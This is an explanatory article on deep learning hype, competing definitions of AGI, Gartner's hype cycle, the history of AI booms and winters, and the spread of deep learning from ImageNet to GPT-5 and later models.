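# Deep learning hype cycles and whether new applications are progress toward general AI

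## What do "hype", "deep learning" and "general AI" mean?

Deep learning is a way of making software in which a many-layered neural network learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Since 2012 researchers have applied it to photographs, speech, the board game Go, protein molecules, hospital scans and mathematical proofs. Enthusiasts tend to announce each success as both a transformation of its field and a step toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning, very roughly, a machine with the breadth of human mental abilities. These claims need different evidence, because a system could transform radiology while providing almost no evidence about general intelligence, or be a real advance toward general intelligence and still be useless in a hospital.

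### How a deep network learns, and how researchers test it

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Numbers go in (the brightness of each pixel in an X-ray, say). Each layer multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function and hands the results to the next layer. The last layer puts out an answer, such as a probability of pneumonia. At the start the weights are random and the answers are worthless. During training, the computer compares the network's answer on an example with the right one, calculates for every weight whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller, and nudges each weight in the direction that shrinks the error. After a great many nudges the network gives good answers on the training examples and, if all has gone well, on new examples of the same sort. Nobody wrote a rule for pneumonia.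 (Nobody can easily read one off the finished weights either, which is part of why people disagree so much about what a given network has learned.)

The phrase "of the same sort" matters because a disease-prediction tool trained on one hospital's images may fail on another's, as Thais (2024) points out in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*.

To test a network, researchers usually run it on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems used to score and compare systems. A benchmark score measures performance on those problems under those conditions, but it is easy to read more into it. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, became the accepted test of visual object recognition. Critics whom Thais cites regard it as a test of a quite specific visual skill, not of vision in general, because its labels come from one particular catalogue of words. The conditions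 matter as much as the problems. GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles that come without instructions, when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The same model scored 62.7% under the standard set-up, which wipes that reasoning after every move, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

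### One task or many

Most deep networks of the 2010s were narrow AI, meaning that each did one task or a small family of tasks. The usual example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) classifies it as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", a label from the 2023 "Levels of AGI" scheme for a system that performs at the 99th percentile of skilled people within a specific domain. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, writes in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) that when the context or task changes a little, a human typically has to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system before it works again.

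A large language model (LLM) also starts with one training task, predicting the next word in a passage of text. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions. It stands out for its range of uses. The same weights can draft a contract, translate a letter and find a bug in a program, because the user states the task in ordinary words. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks this range comes from the training task, since predicting text well requires a good deal of grammar and knowledge about the world. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* reports this view along with a useful distinction between how broad a system is and how good it is. By that distinction, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were already general even though they were barely articulate.

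Goertzel, by contrast, considered the LLMs of mid-2023 still narrow, though their scope was so wide that they did not look narrow to any individual user. He preferred the term "closed-scope" because the models could handle the kinds of tasks people had already put on the internet but could not generalise to very different contexts. That description has become harder to defend. For example, GPT-6 Astra helped to improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers, and the improved result was not already on the internet. The disagreement shows why a simple choice between "narrow" and "general" does not suit LLMs well. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel made the same complaint about the "Levels of AGI" scheme and proposed five degrees of generality instead.

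### What makes a claim hype

Thais defines AI hype as any performance claim, capability narrative or description of a system that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. Empirical support has to come from well-designed, reproducible research, the result has to hold outside the original experiment, and the wording has to match what the researchers measured. By her definition, researchers can report that a model scores highly on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, but claiming on that basis that it "understands language" is hype. She counts a claim as theoretically supported only if it provably follows from statistical or mathematical theory.

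Under this definition, whether a claim is hype depends on the evidence behind it when it is made. A claim can therefore be hype and still come true, and a careful, well-supported forecast can fail without having been hype. Thais's examples include predictions that LLMs would transform search and replace human writers in many fields. She called these outcomes entirely possible, but still considered the predictions hype because the models' proven abilities at the time did not support them.

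Taken literally, the definition is probably too strict, since nobody can run an experiment on the future and every forecast would count as hype. A better test compares the strength of the claim with the strength of the evidence. "Search may change a great deal, for these reasons" is a much weaker claim than "search is finished", so it needs less evidence. Whether claims about a system are hype is also a separate question from how good the system is. Thais calls the recent advances "undoubtedly impressive" in the same paper in which she complains about the hype around them.

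### Where "AGI" came from and how its meaning moved

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) by Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, who argued that it and molecular manufacturing could set off a new arms race. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human mind in essentially any operation that would otherwise need one. The paper got little attention. In 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently came up with the same phrase as a title for a book that Goertzel was putting together. This history comes from *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote.

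Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* that Goertzel had been considering the terms "real AI" and "strong AI". The group wanted a name that would distinguish their ambition from the machine learning then popular, in which each trained algorithm could tackle only one task. Goertzel recalls that during the AI winter of the 1990s, a period of low funding and interest after earlier disappointments, anyone who talked about building thinking machines was considered a "nutcase". The book, published in the 2000s, described AGI as systems with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were built. This definition is vague about what degree is reasonable and which problems count, but it clearly emphasizes learning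 new things and doesn't require a system to outperform anyone.

OpenAI's 2018 charter shifted the emphasis to paid work, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that learned nothing after its release could meet this definition if it already did the work, while one that could learn as flexibly as a ten-year-old child would not. The charter also doesn't specify which tasks count or what "most" means, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out. A later contract between OpenAI and Microsoft was reportedly more specific. Kahn writes that it defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits.

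By 2026 industry leaders were using "AGI" without tying it to any of these definitions. In March Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, agreed with a podcast host that AGI was already here by the host's test, which was whether an AI could start and grow a company worth $1 billion. Huang added that the company would not have to stay that valuable. In September Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" at the launch of GPT-6 Astra but left users to decide whether the model qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He later wrote that the era had begun "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) quotes that remark alongside the AI researcher Gary Marcus's objection that declaring victory without a definition "simply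 muddies the waters". Marcus has a point, because "AGI" used this way names a period, and no test result could count against it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, may agree, since days before the launch he reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). Agüera y Arcas told Musser that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, a machine far beyond any human.

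People who agree about what GPT-4 could do can still disagree about whether it was AGI, because they define the term differently. The "Levels of AGI" scheme classifies the leading language models of 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, as "Emerging AGI", so by that scheme GPT-4 was already AGI in a weak sense. A definition from Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition. GPT-4 scored 27% on it, and GPT-5, released two years later, scored 57%. GPT-4 was nowhere near meeting the charter definition.

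Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, carried out a similar exercise more systematically. He grouped definitions of AGI by what they count as achieving it: performance on tasks, replacement of human labour, a place on a scale of capabilities, a psychological profile, or efficiency in learning new skills. He then tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against each group. Only the performance definitions supported it. The labour definitions could not settle it without evidence that the systems had replaced workers, and the rest did not support it. He chose and scored the definitions by himself, using sources from 2024 and 2025, and some of the negative results may be out of date. For example, GPT-6 Astra has nearly reached the maximum score, in one set-up, on ARC-AGI-3, which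 comes from the skill-learning camp. These limits do not overturn his main conclusion that, because the definitions measure different quantities, better evidence about the systems will not by itself make the definitions agree.

Whether an application is a step toward AGI therefore depends on the definition used. A program that fills in tax returns adds to the paid work that machines can do, so it is some progress under OpenAI's charter. Under the definition in Goertzel's book, it is progress only if the program has also become better at learning things its makers did not foresee.

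### Three claims about a new application

Suppose a company announces a network that reads chest X-rays as well as a radiologist. The announcement may contain up to three claims:

- The network does the task on a test: on this set of images, it is right as often as the doctors.
- The network does the job in the world: in an ordinary hospital, with other scanners, other patients and a waiting list, it gives the help that the hospital needed.
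- The network is a step toward general AI.

Evidence for one of these does not by itself support the next. Burnell and colleagues want to measure AGI with tests of ten mental faculties, from perception to social cognition, but they insist that such tests cannot replace trying a system on the actual workflow it will be used for. Results can also differ between tests. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that GPT-6 Astra did extremely well on ARC-AGI-3 but ranked lower than its predecessor on GDPval-AA, a benchmark of workplace tasks from 44 occupations.

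Passing a test, being useful at work and making progress toward general AI are separate achievements. A pocket calculator would get full marks on any arithmetic test and is used in millions of offices, but nobody considers it a step toward general AI. A chatbot called Eugene Goostman passed a live Turing test competition in 2014, which meant that judges could not reliably tell it from a person, but it had almost none of a person's other abilities. Nobody solves ARC-AGI-3's puzzles for a living, yet Greg Kamradt, who runs the foundation behind it, saw "meaningful progress towards generalization" in Astra's result. He also said that the foundation was not calling the model AGI. Unlike the real world, the puzzle worlds are closed and follow fixed rules.

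### Three senses of "step"

Even with a definition of AGI in hand, people mean different things when they call an application a step toward it.

People who call a new application progress toward general AI may mean that its success is evidence that the method is general. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, used one learning procedure to master Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, which showed that the procedure could work for more than one game. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the Go network could not play chess. Brockman was making a claim about method when he told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that text models are "going to go to AGI". His claim would be supported if the same approach worked in field after field with little tailoring by hand.

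Or they may mean that learning one task makes a system better at others. Researchers call this transfer, and the AlphaZero networks lacked it. Success on the new task alone doesn't show whether transfer has occurred. A fairly direct test is to train one of two otherwise identical models on the new task, then compare the two on tasks that neither has practised.

In the remaining sense, an application is progress if it brings in money, chips, data or tools that speed up later research, regardless of what the system has learned. Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI had put its technology to use partly to help sustain the business and partly to get practice with real-world effects. Tools can also help research more directly. OpenAI said that other models played a significant part in supervising the training of GPT-6 Astra. But applications also compete for resources. OpenAI gave up video generation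 in 2026, and Brockman explained that it would not have enough computing power even for its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. A product might therefore help pay for research into general AI even if its own method contributes nothing to that research, or slow the research by using up chips, however clever the product is.

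## Does enthusiasm for AI follow a cycle?

People who expect the current enthusiasm for deep learning to end badly often describe it as part of a hype cycle, in which expectations of a technology rise, collapse and partly recover. The phrase comes from a chart that Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the technology research firm Gartner, drew in 1995. A reliable pattern would help investors and researchers predict roughly what happens next, but the evidence for one is thin. AI's own history also fits the curve less well than the usual story implies, in which booms in the 1960s and 1980s were each followed by an "AI winter".

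### Gartner's curve

The chart is a single curved line. Its height stands for expectations and its length for time, with no scale on either axis. Gartner divides it into five phases:

- Innovation Trigger: a breakthrough or a product launch gets people talking.
- Peak of Inflated Expectations: more people use the technology, but the excitement is still ahead of the proof.
- Trough of Disillusionment: early users complain of poor performance and low returns, and the excitement fades.
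- Slope of Enlightenment: some users see benefits, and others work out how to fit the technology to their own organizations.
- Plateau of Productivity: the technology goes mainstream.

Every year Gartner's analysts place dozens of technologies along the hype cycle curve. In *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, Linden and Fenn (2003) offered the charts to companies as a way to separate hype from reality and decide when to act. Gartner also tells clients that the method shows how a technology "will evolve over time". That forecast depends on both halves of the curve. Hardly anyone disputes the first half, that people get overexcited about new inventions, but technologies that disappoint people must also recover often enough for clients to plan around it.

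It is hard to tell where a technology is on the curve, as AI shows. Gartner put machine learning at the peak in 2016 (Bushell-Embling, *Machine learning, blockchain reaching peak hype*, 2016). In the summer of 2024 it moved cloud AI services, which companies rent over the internet, from the slope back into the trough, although technologies are supposed to move only forward along the curve (THE Journal, *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'*, 2024). That August it placed generative AI, which produces text and images, past the peak and heading for the trough (BigDATAwire, *GenAI Begins Journey Into Trough of Disillusionment*, 2024). But Senator, writing after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, thought generative AI was only just approaching the peak (*Implications for AI Research*, 2026). Nobody can show that either placement is wrong, because expectation has no unit of measurement.

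### Do technologies follow it?

Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for the hype cycle's curve in Gartner's own technology databases. If the model works, a technology's positions in successive years should trace a peak, a disappointment and a recovery. They found inconsistencies in Gartner's reports and suggested looking for the same pattern within older models of how technologies develop, which would keep the idea of hype but not necessarily the hype cycle.

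In the same year, the investor Michael Mullany reviewed the charts in an essay that Predictive Analytics World republished. The technologies on the first chart, from 1995, had fared very differently. Object-oriented programming had become so common that people no longer noticed it, while "emergent computing" had disappeared from public view. Speech recognition had looked nearly finished in 1995 but took decades longer. Mullany concluded that the median technology does not follow the cycle.

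The Economist extended Mullany's work in 2024, using Gartner's data and some calculations of its own. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go all the way from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread use. Of those that fall into the trough, it estimated that six in ten never climb out. If both figures describe the same set of technologies, then out of 100 technologies about 50 fall into the trough, and 20 of those recover. The other 50 never fall into it, and some of them become popular anyway. These are rough numbers, and they come from technologies that Gartner thought worth charting, but they give little reason to assume that a technology in the trough will recover.

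The curve feels right partly because of survivor bias, the mistake of judging a process only by the cases that came through it. Suppose that analysts put ten technologies in the trough and six of them fail. If those six are dropped from later charts, a reader ten years on sees four technologies climbing the slope and no failures. The blogger David Gerard points out that entries do disappear from Gartner's charts in this way. Others are added late. The smartphone first appeared in 2006, already on the slope, without ever having been at the peak. Mullany adds that people also tidy up their memory of a technology's history once they know how it ended. According to Prospect's *Escaping the tech hype cycle*, tech hype in general makes people feel that a certain future is coming whether they like it or not. The curve fits that feeling because it has no branch for failure.

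A cycle can also last from 10 to 30 years, Gartner's Mark Raskino told The Irish Times in *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*. A technology that has made no progress for fifteen years might therefore have failed or still be partway through its cycle.

### Promises that turn into requirements

Sociologists have a better account of why enthusiasm rises and falls, though it doesn't yield a neat curve. They study how expectations change behaviour in the present, whether or not the expected future arrives.

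In 1993 Harro van Lente, a scholar of innovation, described what he called promise-requirement cycles. A researcher begins with a fairly vague promise, such as a machine that understands speech. The promise attracts money and staff, and protects the project from some criticism while it has few results. Funders and users then turn the promise into specific requirements and check progress against them. Good results make the next promise more believable, but if results are poor, the researcher has to qualify the promise, explain the delay or lose support.

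DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, went through this cycle with speech recognition in the 1970s. Its officials wanted a system that pilots could command by voice, and believed that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had promised one. The researchers' system could recognize spoken English only if the words came in a particular order, and DARPA cancelled the contract, worth $3 million a year, in 1974. Patrick Winston, who ran the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fortune magazine in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Luke Muehlhauser (2016) quotes the remark in a history of AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

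This mechanism explains why a disappointment can hurt a field even while it is making progress. Harpy, one of the speech programs at Carnegie Mellon, came closest to meeting DARPA's original goals, and successful commercial products later used technology from the same group. The funders were disappointed because the results did not match what they thought they were buying.

Hype doesn't rise and fall in the same way in every field. *Comparing technological hype cycles* (van Lente, Spitters and Peine, 2013) describes patterns that varied a lot across internet telephone calls, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity (materials that carry electricity without resistance, at less extreme cold than earlier superconductors need). How well a field coped with disappointment depended on how expectations at different levels affected one another. In AI, the levels might be a single product,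 an approach such as neural networks, and the general idea of intelligent machines. A product's failure may do little damage while people still believe in the approach, but it can do a great deal if they had taken the product as proof that the approach worked.

Such feedback could produce Gartner's curve. In *Modeling Hype*, a 2026 simulation study, expectations respond to how well a technology performs, media attention amplifies them, and adoption funds further improvement. Preliminary runs produced an overshoot, a slowdown after disappointment and then a recovery. But the depth and timing of the slump depended strongly on how responsive the media were, how slowly people changed their expectations and how fast the technology improved. The researchers have yet to calibrate the model against industry evidence, so it shows only that the curve could arise this way.

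The chart may now be part of the feedback. Sociologists who interviewed Fenn and other analysts argue that analyst firms manage hype as well as describe it, and call the result "tamed hype". Fenn told them that the first chart was an "adopter beware" message. Later versions advised companies on when to buy. Bold companies could buy early, cautious ones could wait until others had made the mistakes, and the trough might offer a bargain. Technology companies began to hire specialists to coach them on presenting their claims to analysts, and began to describe their products in the analysts' categories. If buyers and sellers both plan around the curve, some technologies may follow it partly for that reason. The sociologists admit that wilder hype continues, and that nobody has yet shown how far the chart has changed companies' decisions.

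### The perceptron and the optimism of the 1960s

Enthusiasm for AI began long before Gartner drew its chart. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, an electronic machine that learned to sort images into two categories by altering its connections whenever it gave a wrong answer. The New York Times reported that the US Navy, which had funded the work, expected it to lead to machines that could "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The Conversation calls this an early case of AI hype, and it was, because sorting images into two categories gave no grounds for predicting consciousness. The Times story was a brief item deep inside the paper, however, so it is a poor measure of how excited the public was. Deep networks, the perceptron's many-layered descendants, can now talk, see and write, so more of the Navy's forecast came true than its critics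 could have expected, but it was still hype in 1958.

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons could not compute certain functions, including "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Networks with more layers do not have this limitation, but nobody knew how to train them at the time. Funding for neural networks dwindled to almost nothing.

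Most leading AI researchers had by then chosen a different approach, in which a programmer writes rules for manipulating symbols, and they were optimistic about it. Some believed that understanding how to play great chess would mean understanding the core of human intellect, so they saw progress in chess as progress toward general intelligence. Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosive development of science in 1978. By 1970 he expected a sufficiently intelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

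Muehlhauser went back to the original sources for many such predictions and found that later writers often exaggerate them. The best example is a 1970 article in Life magazine that quoted Minsky as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The journalist had also described Shakey, a robot that could barely manage a straight corridor, as fit to explore the moon alone for months, and had called Alan Turing "Ronald". The Conversation's article warning about hype still reports the forecast as something Minsky said. Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation, which was also wrong.

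Muehlhauser is probably too generous to Simon, who wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that this meant human-level AI, because Simon also expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines could also do, just as a lawyer who types faster than any typist may still do better to hire one. So Simon could expect people to go on driving excavators and still believe that machines would be able to do the work. He also wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years, a passage that the historian Thomas Haigh quotes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM.

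Still, the famous optimists did not speak for everyone. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, only 27% expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, while 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. The largest group thus expected it after 2022, which looks like a pretty good answer today. Muehlhauser also notes that the great majority of early publications did not discuss timing. A history based on the boldest quotations will therefore exaggerate both the peak of optimism and the decline that followed.

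### The cuts of the 1970s

The first AI winter is usually dated from about 1974 to 1980. The US government had already stopped funding machine translation after a damning expert report in 1966. In 1973 a report by the mathematician James Lighthill helped to end most British government support for AI, and the US Congress barred DARPA from funding research without a direct military purpose.

Haigh doubts that these events added up to a winter for the field. He found that membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American association for computing, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by the middle of 1978, during the supposed winter. The association as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. References to "artificial intelligence" in English-language books also kept rising through the decade. The cuts hit a few elite laboratories. Their members later gave the keynote speeches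 and wrote the memoirs, so this history has a survivor bias too, because it treats the bad years of the best-known people as everyone's.

Membership figures don't measure research progress, and people who joined to read a newsletter weren't necessarily working on AI. But the figures do show that funding and grassroots interest can move in opposite directions. Historians who look at other measures disagree about whether the field was growing or declining. Muehlhauser quotes the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who called the years from roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" because the promise of applications kept overall funding up. Ambitions for general AI did shrink, however. By the mid-1970s most researchers had realized how hard human-level AI would be, and few experts talked about it as a prospect for the next couple of decades.

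The Lighthill report also bears on the jump from particular successes to general AI. Britain's Science Research Council commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important one in the country. Lighthill was happy to support industrial automation and the study of the brain, but he objected to the idea of a single science of machine intelligence connecting the two. As Haigh explains, drawing on the historian Jon Agar, researchers had built vast promises on narrow achievements by blurring the difference between them. This won them support but also left them open to Lighthill's criticism.

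### The expert-system boom and bust

The 1980s come much closer to the classic curve. The technology was the expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist, wrote down candidate rules, ran them on test cases, and traced each mistake back to the rule that caused it. XCON, the best-known example, started with 480 rules and turned customers' computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) into factory instructions. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts that DEC boasted of saving more than $40 million a year with XCON and a related system.

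Investment in AI rose sharply in the 1980s. Japan announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and the US and British governments responded with their own programmes. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

During this boom, companies were mostly buying help with specific jobs. Muehlhauser found only three predictions about human-level AI published by individuals between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated from the growth of computing power and had little connection to expert systems, though the collection he used is small and perhaps biased. Some projects were more ambitious. Doug Lenat's Cyc project, for example, set out to enter an encyclopedia's worth of everyday knowledge by hand, after which the system was supposed to learn the rest by reading. But because relatively few buyers expected general AI, the collapse that followed is weak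 evidence about what happens when people do expect it.

In 1984, during the AI boom, Drew McDermott of Yale University opened a conference panel by warning that expectations were too high. He described a worst case in which the military's autonomous vehicles failed, Japan gave up, every start-up went under, and researchers renamed their projects to avoid the word AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that might follow an atomic war. McDermott considered it unlikely, but much of it then happened. DARPA dropped its autonomous vehicle project at the end of 1987, the start-ups closed or were sold, and the market for computers built to run AI programs collapsed once ordinary workstations could do the same work for less money. By 2010, books mentioned AI less than a third as often as they had at the peak.

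Expert systems disappointed users because they could not learn and gave unreliable answers outside the area their rules covered. They were also expensive to maintain. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems, so a technology meant to replace scarce experts had created a need for more of them. Doing one task well also often made little difference to the whole job. Senator gives the example of medical diagnosis, which takes up only a small part of a doctor's working day.

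A much-promoted technology of the period could also succeed. Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Relational databases also began as a bold idea that many people doubted, went through impressive prototypes, and reached the market through start-ups with close ties to universities. But they became standard equipment in large companies and made Oracle one of the most successful businesses in the world. In 1982, it would have been hard to tell from the excitement alone which of the two would succeed.

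Expert systems didn't vanish entirely. Senator notes that rule-based processing became a feature of databases, including Oracle's. Under the hype curve, this could be either the Plateau of Productivity, reached under another name, or the end of an industry.

### What the pattern can predict

The expert-system boom is the only episode before 2012 in which money, public discussion and the number of companies all rose and fell together. The perceptron had a burst of publicity and then a long decline in funding, and the optimism of the 1960s faded while the field itself grew. One full boom and bust and two partial ones are weak evidence that enthusiasm for AI follows a regular cycle.

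The recovery fits Gartner's chart worst of all, because on the chart the technology that recovers is the same one that disappointed people. AI came back in the 2010s through neural networks, an approach that experts of the previous boom had written off. Elaine Rich dismissed it in two sentences of a 1983 textbook, saying that no attempt to build a learning program from a random network had had any success. People working on neural networks carried on under labels such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition". In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, Haigh suggests that AI got more interesting once people had stopped caring about it. The pessimism of 1995 was a very poor guide to what computers could learn, but anyone who bought expert-system companies expecting a recovery would also have been badly wrong.

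The term "cycle" describes the pattern of promises better than it predicts when, or whether, disappointment will follow. Researchers who depend on funders expecting spectacular results have a reason to promise more than they can deliver, and the funders eventually ask for what they were promised. This is very likely to keep happening, but it does not always end in disappointment, because sometimes a technology does what its promoters said it would. Senator allows for three outcomes of the present boom: disillusionment, a gradual settling into realistic use, and an "explosion" in which the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world. He puts the internet in the last group, despite the hype of the late 1990s.

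Past AI winters are a weak reason to expect another one soon, and past recoveries are no better a reason to invest during a slump. McDermott's warning was more useful because he named the vehicles that had to drive, the government programmes that had to produce something and the companies that had to stay interested. People could then check whether each of these things was happening.

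## How did enthusiasm for deep learning spread after 2012?

Neural networks came back into fashion after an image-recognition contest in 2012, and over the next decade the enthusiasm spread from photographs to games and then to text. Researchers and companies usually accompanied each success with a prediction. By 2025 the predictions so far exceeded what the products could do that one disappointing release convinced many commentators that progress was stalling. About nine months later, AI systems began to solve famous mathematical problems.

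### Photographs

The 2012 contest used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Each program had to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, many of them breeds of dog, and could make five guesses per picture. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep network now called AlexNet. Its five guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Banks had used networks with a similar basic design to read cheques in the 1990s, but the Toronto group had about 1.2 million training pictures and two video-game graphics chips, which finished the training in under a week.

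That November Hinton told the New York Times that the approach "scales beautifully", meaning that the networks would improve if people just made them bigger and faster. His prediction has held up well. Google bought the three researchers' company within months. By early 2015 a Microsoft team had cut the error to just under 5%, slightly better than the 5.1% of a person who had practised the task. Some headlines announced that computers now beat people at recognizing images, though the Microsoft researchers had written in their paper that their result did not show this for object recognition in general. By then other developers were training similar networks on hospital scans and video of roads.

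### Games

DeepMind, then a small London company, applied deep networks to Atari video games in 2013. Its network received only the pixels on the screen and the score. For each possible joystick move, it estimated how many points would eventually follow. After each move, the computer added the points just scored to the network's new estimate of the points still to come, compared the total with the earlier estimate, and adjusted the network's weights to shrink the difference. The program beat earlier programs on six of seven games and an expert human player on three. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly for more than $500 million.

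In 2015 DeepMind's researchers published results on 49 games in Nature. Their program reached at least three quarters of a professional games tester's score on 29 of them. They described it as the first artificial agent "capable of learning to excel at a diverse array of challenging tasks". That description fit the learning procedure, which they did not adjust from game to game, but no single network could play all the games. They trained a new one for each game, on the equivalent of about 38 days of play. The method also failed almost completely at Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player must make a long series of moves before scoring.

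Go was much harder because it has too many possible positions for a computer to search them all. DeepMind's AlphaGo used one network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, and searched ahead through the moves that looked best. It learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Many experts had thought such a win was ten years away.

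DeepMind's researchers published AlphaGo's method in January 2016, after the program beat the European Go champion. They wrote that the result gave hope that "human-level performance can now be achieved in other seemingly intractable artificial intelligence domains". DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis hoped the techniques might one day help with climate modelling and the analysis of disease. Some of these hopes came true. DeepMind later had great success in predicting the shapes of proteins, for example, but it had to design and train a new system to do so because AlphaGo could only play Go.

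### One model for many tasks

Before about 2020, a company that wanted to translate its customers' emails and pick out the angry ones would usually have trained or retrained a separate network for each job, using thousands of labelled examples. In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3, a large language model with 175 billion weights, on a huge body of text, mostly from the web. GPT-3 could attempt both jobs without retraining.

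Suppose someone types three English words, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English word. The most likely continuation is the French for the fourth word, so a good enough text predictor will supply it, without any change to its weights. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI tested GPT-3 on dozens of tasks in this way in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). It could do a wide range of tasks, but its performance was very uneven. Given a few worked examples, it got about 80% of three-digit additions right but only about a quarter of four-digit ones.

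The philosopher David Chalmers thought that GPT-3 showed "hints of general intelligence". Sam Altman was more cautious, even though his company, OpenAI, had made the model. He wrote in July 2020 that "the GPT-3 hype is way too much" and that the model still made very silly mistakes.

Using one model for many tasks also made hype easier. People watching AlphaGo had no reason to think it could write a contract, but someone who gets a good poem from a language model can easily assume that its legal advice is just as good, and may not know enough law to notice if it isn't.

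On November 30, 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a model from the same family, further trained on human ratings of its answers. It was free and worked like a messaging app. A million people signed up within five days, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Far more people could now try the technology, although the technology itself had not suddenly improved. Altman warned in December that ChatGPT was "incredibly limited" and that nobody should rely on it for anything important yet.

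Within a few months the claims got bigger. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and researchers at Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, tried it on problems in mathematics, programming, law and medicine. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues wrote that people could reasonably view it as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. Altman, who had earlier been more cautious, wrote in January 2025 that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI". Marcus (2026) calls this a bluff in *Sam Altman and the day Nvidia’s meteoric rise came to an end*. By the time Altman wrote it, investors were betting on AGI too, and the share price of the chip maker Nvidia had risen more than tenfold since ChatGPT came out.

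### The disappointment with GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, after Altman compared it to an expert with a doctorate in any subject. He also told a podcaster that he felt useless beside it. According to Lovely, in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, a Slovenian edition of an MIT Technology Review article, many people expected a big step toward AGI. GPT-5 got the best results on benchmarks, but many users felt, perhaps unfairly, that it was a step back in everyday use.

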